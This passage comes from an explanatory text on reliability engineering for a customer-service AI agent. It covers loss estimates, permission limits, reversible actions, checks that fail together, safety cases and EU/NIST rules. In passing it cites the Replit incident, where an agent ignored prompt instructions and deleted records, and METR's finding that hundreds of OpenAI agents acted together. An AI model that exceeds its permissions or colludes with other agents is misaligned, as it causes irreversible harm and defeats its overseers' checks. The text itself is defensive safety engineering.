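| Mass deletion of records | 0.1 | €5 million | €500,000 |
| Total | | | €950,000 |

The company can measure the first two frequencies by replaying a few thousand old conversations. Takeovers are harder to measure, since even 300,000 conversations without one would only show that the rate is probably below one in 100,000. The figure for mass deletion is a guess, because confirming a rate of one in ten million would take about 30 million conversations. That guess accounts for more than half of the total. The company would do better to make mass deletion impossible than to refine the guess.

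Failures with the same expected loss can also differ in ways that matter. Wrong refunds and takeovers cost the same in total, but a takeover can ruin one customer's finances. Suppose the company therefore sets two limits before testing. Total expected loss must not exceed €50,000 a year, and takeovers must not happen more than once in five years.

### Limiting what the agent can do

The simplest safeguard is to remove abilities the agent doesn't need. The phone company can let it open only the account of the customer who is logged in, change one record per conversation and delete nothing. The database has to enforce these rules, because an instruction in the prompt is only more input to the network, which it may not follow, as the Replit incident shows. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends restricting an agent's authority like that of an untrusted account and checking each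 action with a separate program that the agent cannot alter.

Narrowing the permitted inputs helps even against limits set by computational hardness. If the agent handles only billing and account questions, it never has to decrypt a message. Narrowing can also keep a hard problem small. Suppose the agent arranges technicians' visits. Finding a route that reaches every customer in the promised time slot is NP-complete in general, but a route limited to ten visits has only 3,628,800 possible orders, and a program can try them all.

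Making actions reversible reduces the loss from a failure, whatever its cause. The company could keep the old version of each record for 30 days and email the customer after every change. If 95% of customers notice an unwanted change in time and restoring the record costs €5, the average loss falls from €100 to about €10, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before. But nobody can take back a disclosed password, and money sent to a criminal is seldom recovered. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* therefore advises requiring approval for irreversible actions until use has shown that the controls work.

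### Declining, checking and repeating

An agent can also decline a request and hand it over to an employee, which *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts as reliable behaviour when the agent lacks support for an answer. As explained earlier, this helps with computationally hard requests only if the agent can recognise them. If the agent hands over 2% of conversations and each takes ten minutes, employees also spend about 3,300 hours a year handling them, or roughly two full-time jobs.

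Some answers, like the 3-SAT solutions described earlier, are much easier to check than to find. A program can check a proposed route by going through the visits once and comparing each arrival time with the promised slot, so it can reject every invalid route. However, if the agent finds no route, the check cannot show that no valid route exists. It also doesn't show that a valid route is the shortest.

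Exact checking does not help with every hard task. If a network predicts a bit that a cipher computes with an unknown key, nobody without the key can check the prediction. The check must also cover what people want. A program can recalculate a refund from the customer's bills, but it cannot check whether the agent chose the right reason for the refund, so some wrong refunds can still pass. Using another language model to judge the refund is not an exact check, because the second model can make mistakes too.

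Running the agent several times and taking the majority answer helps only against instability. If each run independently gets a yes-or-no question right with probability $p$, the majority of three runs is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

For $p=0.8$ this is about 0.90. If the agent can only guess on a hard question, $p=0.5$ and the vote is still right half the time. If the agent usually gets a question wrong, with $p=0.3$, voting lowers its accuracy to about 0.22.

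Human review helps with computationally hard tasks only if reviewers know something the network doesn't or can find it out, for instance by phoning the customer. People can't decrypt a message without the key, for example, any more than a network can. Reviewers also miss errors. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which people overlooked some of language models' mistakes, particularly on difficult questions. Rare failures are especially easy to miss. If ten of 50,000 requests to change contact details come from impostors who fool the agent, an employee who reviews 50 requests a day will see one of those ten about every 100 working days.

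| Safeguard | Against a hardness limit | Against an instability |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower inputs and actions | Yes, if they exclude the hard requests or keep them small | Limits the damage |
| Abstention | Yes, if the system recognises hard requests | Yes, if the system can tell when it is likely to fail |
| Exact checking | Yes, if a correct answer is easy to check | Yes |
| Reversible actions | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
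| Human review | Only if people have more information or ability | Yes, but people miss some errors |
| Majority vote over several runs | No | Yes, if most runs are right |

Suppose the phone company adds one safeguard for each failure, and an employee who checks identities catches nine in ten impostors. The list now looks like this:

| Failure | Safeguard | Times a year | Loss each time | Expected loss a year |
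|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | A program recalculates the amount | 100 | €40 | €4,000 |
| Unwanted change | Customers can reverse it | 500 | €10 | €5,000 |
| Account takeover | An employee checks identity | 1 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Mass deletion | The agent has no permission to delete | 0.001 | €5 million | €5,000 |
| Total | | | | €34,000 |

The last frequency is still a guess and allows for a mistake in the permission settings. The total is below the €50,000 limit, but one takeover a year is five times the limit for takeovers.

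### When two checks miss the same failure

An obvious remedy is a second check. If two checks each miss 1% of bad changes and their misses are independent, both miss

$$0.01\times0.01=0.0001,$$

or 0.01%. But suppose that a fifth of each check's misses have a common cause, such as a misleading entry in the database that both checks rely on. Then 0.2% of bad changes get past both checks for that reason alone. Each check misses another 0.8% independently, so the total is about

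$$0.002+0.008^2\approx0.0021,$$

or 0.21%. Out of 10,000 bad changes, about 21 get past both checks instead of one. A third check with the same weakness would hardly help, since it would still miss the 20 with the common cause.

Copies of the same model are likely to share weaknesses. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which agents built on one model strongly tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates underestimates the chance that they all fail at once. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that hundreds of OpenAI agents had acted together, which is further evidence that copies do not fail independently.

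If a yes-or-no question is so hard that two networks can only guess, their agreement is no evidence that the answer is right, even if their errors are independent. They will agree half the time, and half of those agreements will be wrong.

The phone company's second check could be a message to the customer's old email address, with a week to object before the change takes effect. Suppose this also stops nine in ten impostors. If the two checks fail independently, one takeover in ten years remains, which is well within the limit. But an impostor who already controls the customer's email account can intercept the message, and can also find the answers to the employee's questions in old emails. If a fifth of each check's misses have this cause, the expected number of takeovers a year is

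$$10\times(0.02+0.08^2)\approx0.26,$$

or about one in four years, which is above the limit. The decision therefore depends on an assumption of independence that the company can hardly test with so few cases.

Removing the agent's ability to change contact details would be safer. Customers would have to use the company's website, which already has login checks. Takeovers would still be possible, but the agent would no longer add another way to commit them. If the agent's contribution to takeovers is then negligible, its total expected loss is about €14,000 a year.

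### Releasing in stages and counting incidents

The company can offer the agent to a few customers first, so that unexpected failures harm fewer people. By the estimates above, the first 10,000 conversations should include about five unwanted changes and one wrong refund. A much higher number of either would be a reason to stop. But the company would learn little about rare failures from this stage. Even if the agent caused ten takeovers a year, the chance of seeing one in the first 10,000 conversations would be only about 10%.

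After release, incident counts are useful only with a record of how much people used the system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* shows this with tests of self-driving cars on California roads from December 2017 to November 2019. It counts disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode, often with no crash. Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58, but Waymo's cars drove much further. Zoox's rate was 0.593 per 1,000 miles, about seven times Waymo's rate of 0.083.

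The same data show how easily people can mistake chance for progress. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied so much that the real trend could have been flat. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month, a clearer improvement. The phone company's records for its agent should include the number of conversations and actions, the version in use, and the severity of each failure.

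Incident reports also help engineers decide what to repair first. Zhao describes Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Repairing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. So a long list of repaired faults is weak evidence that a system has become more reliable.

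### Targets that testing cannot confirm

Some industries set much stricter limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To show by testing alone that a system meets this target, at 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion flight hours without such an error. Flying continuously, one aircraft would take about 342,000 years to complete those hours, and 10,000 aircraft would take about 34 years.

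IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, sets four levels of strictness. A safety function that is seldom needed must fail less than one time in ten at the lowest level and less than one time in 10,000 at the highest. About 30,000 independent trials without a failure would support a claim to the highest level, so testing is feasible if engineers can reproduce realistic emergencies. For functions that work continuously, however, the highest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, a rate far too low to confirm by testing.

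Two papers from 1993 explain why software engineers cannot easily avoid this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli showed that testing for such low failure rates takes far too long. They also examined combining several separately written programs, which would help if the programs failed independently, but confirming that they do, at the rates required, takes about as much testing as before.

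Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose someone begins with no reason to favour one failure rate over another, and the system then runs for a time $t$ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time $s$ without failing is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

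After one clean year, the chance of a second is therefore only 50%. The record would have to be 99 years long to give a 99% chance of a clean next year. A shorter record is enough only if there are other strong reasons to trust the system, such as a simple design that engineers can analyse completely.

Flight software gets much of its credibility from a strict development process, in which engineers trace each part of the program to a requirement. Developers cannot trace a neural network's weights in this way, because training sets them. Formal verifiers can prove some properties of small networks, but they cannot prove that a large language model always treats customers correctly.

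Testers can, however, run a network much faster than they can fly an aircraft, and they can often run a million trials. But they usually lack a million realistic cases and a dependable way to judge the results. Even one severe failure per million conversations, at ten minutes each, would be one in about 167,000 hours, or 6,000 times the rate set as the aviation target. That may be acceptable for handling refunds but not for flight controls. In applications with targets as strict as aviation's, a simpler system should be able to override the network, and overall safety should depend mainly on that simpler system.

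### The same agent can be less reliable for some customers

Zhao argues that reliability is a property of a system and its users together, because people ask for different things and word their requests differently. Let $P_u(d)$ be the share of requests from a group of users $u$ that concern task $d$, and let $K_u(x\mid d)$ be how often these users express that task as the input $x$. If the network fails on $x$ with probability $f(x)$, the group's failure rate is

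$$\sum_d P_u(d)\sum_x K_u(x\mid d)\,f(x).$$

A model's error rate can depend heavily on the mix of questions it receives. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the first set and 10% resembled the second, about 13% of the answers would be wrong. With the proportions reversed, about 41% would be wrong. Wording and layout matter too. Sclar and colleagues, also cited by Zhao, found that changing only the format of a prompt could change the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points.

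An average can therefore hide an unacceptable risk to a minority. Suppose the phone company's agent fails in 0.2% of conversations with the 95% of customers who write in their first language, and in 4% of conversations with the other 5%. The overall rate is 0.39%, which would meet a limit of 0.5%, but the second group's rate is eight times that limit. The company could set a limit for each large group, or send the second group's requests to employees until the agent improves.

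Zhao recommends stating in advance which users, failures and version of the system a claim covers, and how strong the evidence must be. In one illustration, a company accepts a support system only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations contain a serious failure. Tests give an estimate of 1.8%, but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the company rejects the system. Twelve failures in 670 independent conversations could produce this result. With 27 failures in 1,500 conversations, the estimate would still be 1.8%, but the bound would be just below 2.5% and the system would pass.

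Zhao proposes this as a research programme and has not yet tested the whole method. The division into groups is also difficult, because small groups provide few test cases and privacy rules may prevent a company from identifying them. But the central argument follows from the formula.

### Writing the argument down

Engineers in high-risk industries collect such evidence in a *safety case*, a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The argument divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* proposes a similar document, a "reliability case", which also specifies when the evidence expires.

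The phone company's main claim might be that this version of the agent, with its present permissions, keeps expected losses below €50,000 a year. Four smaller claims would cover the four kinds of failure. The company would use tests as evidence about refunds and an inspection of the database's permissions as evidence about mass deletion. If it changed the model or the agent's instructions, or added a tool, it would have to review the affected claims.

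Writing the argument down makes weak points easier to find. A reviewer could ask why the two checks against impostors should fail independently, or where the refund check's 98% figure came from. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* acknowledges that researchers have not yet measured the effect of many recommended agent controls on reliability in use, so the company has to test its own safeguards. For example, it could plant 300 realistic wrong refunds. If the refund check caught them all, the company could be 95% confident that the check misses fewer than about 1% of such errors.

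A safety case can still be wrong, especially if the team that wrote it looked only for supporting evidence. Someone outside the team should try to refute it before anyone accepts the remaining risk. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend requiring more reliability as an agent becomes more autonomous. An agent that completes 90% of tasks may be useful if an employee approves each action, but not if it acts alone.

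### What NIST and the EU say about acceptable risk

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), a voluntary framework that NIST is revising, recommends that organisations decide how much risk they will tolerate and document the decision. They should show that the remaining risk is within this tolerance and that the system can "fail safely", particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. The framework assigns responsibility for decisions about risk to executive leaders, so at the phone company a senior manager, not the engineers who built the agent, should accept the remaining risk of €14,000 a year.

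The EU's AI Act makes similar duties compulsory for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, a provider must reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, is "judged to be acceptable". It must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate. It must also give users information and, where appropriate, training, and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen beforehand.

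The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. These can still include some failures caused by computational hardness, because the provider can often design the system to exclude or decline certain requests even if no efficient training method could teach a network to answer them.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and may achieve this through backups or fail-safe plans. The article does not require perfect reliability or set a maximum failure rate.

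These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples of the first group. An agent that only pays refunds and updates records would probably not be in either group, but one that also decided which customers could buy a phone on credit might be.
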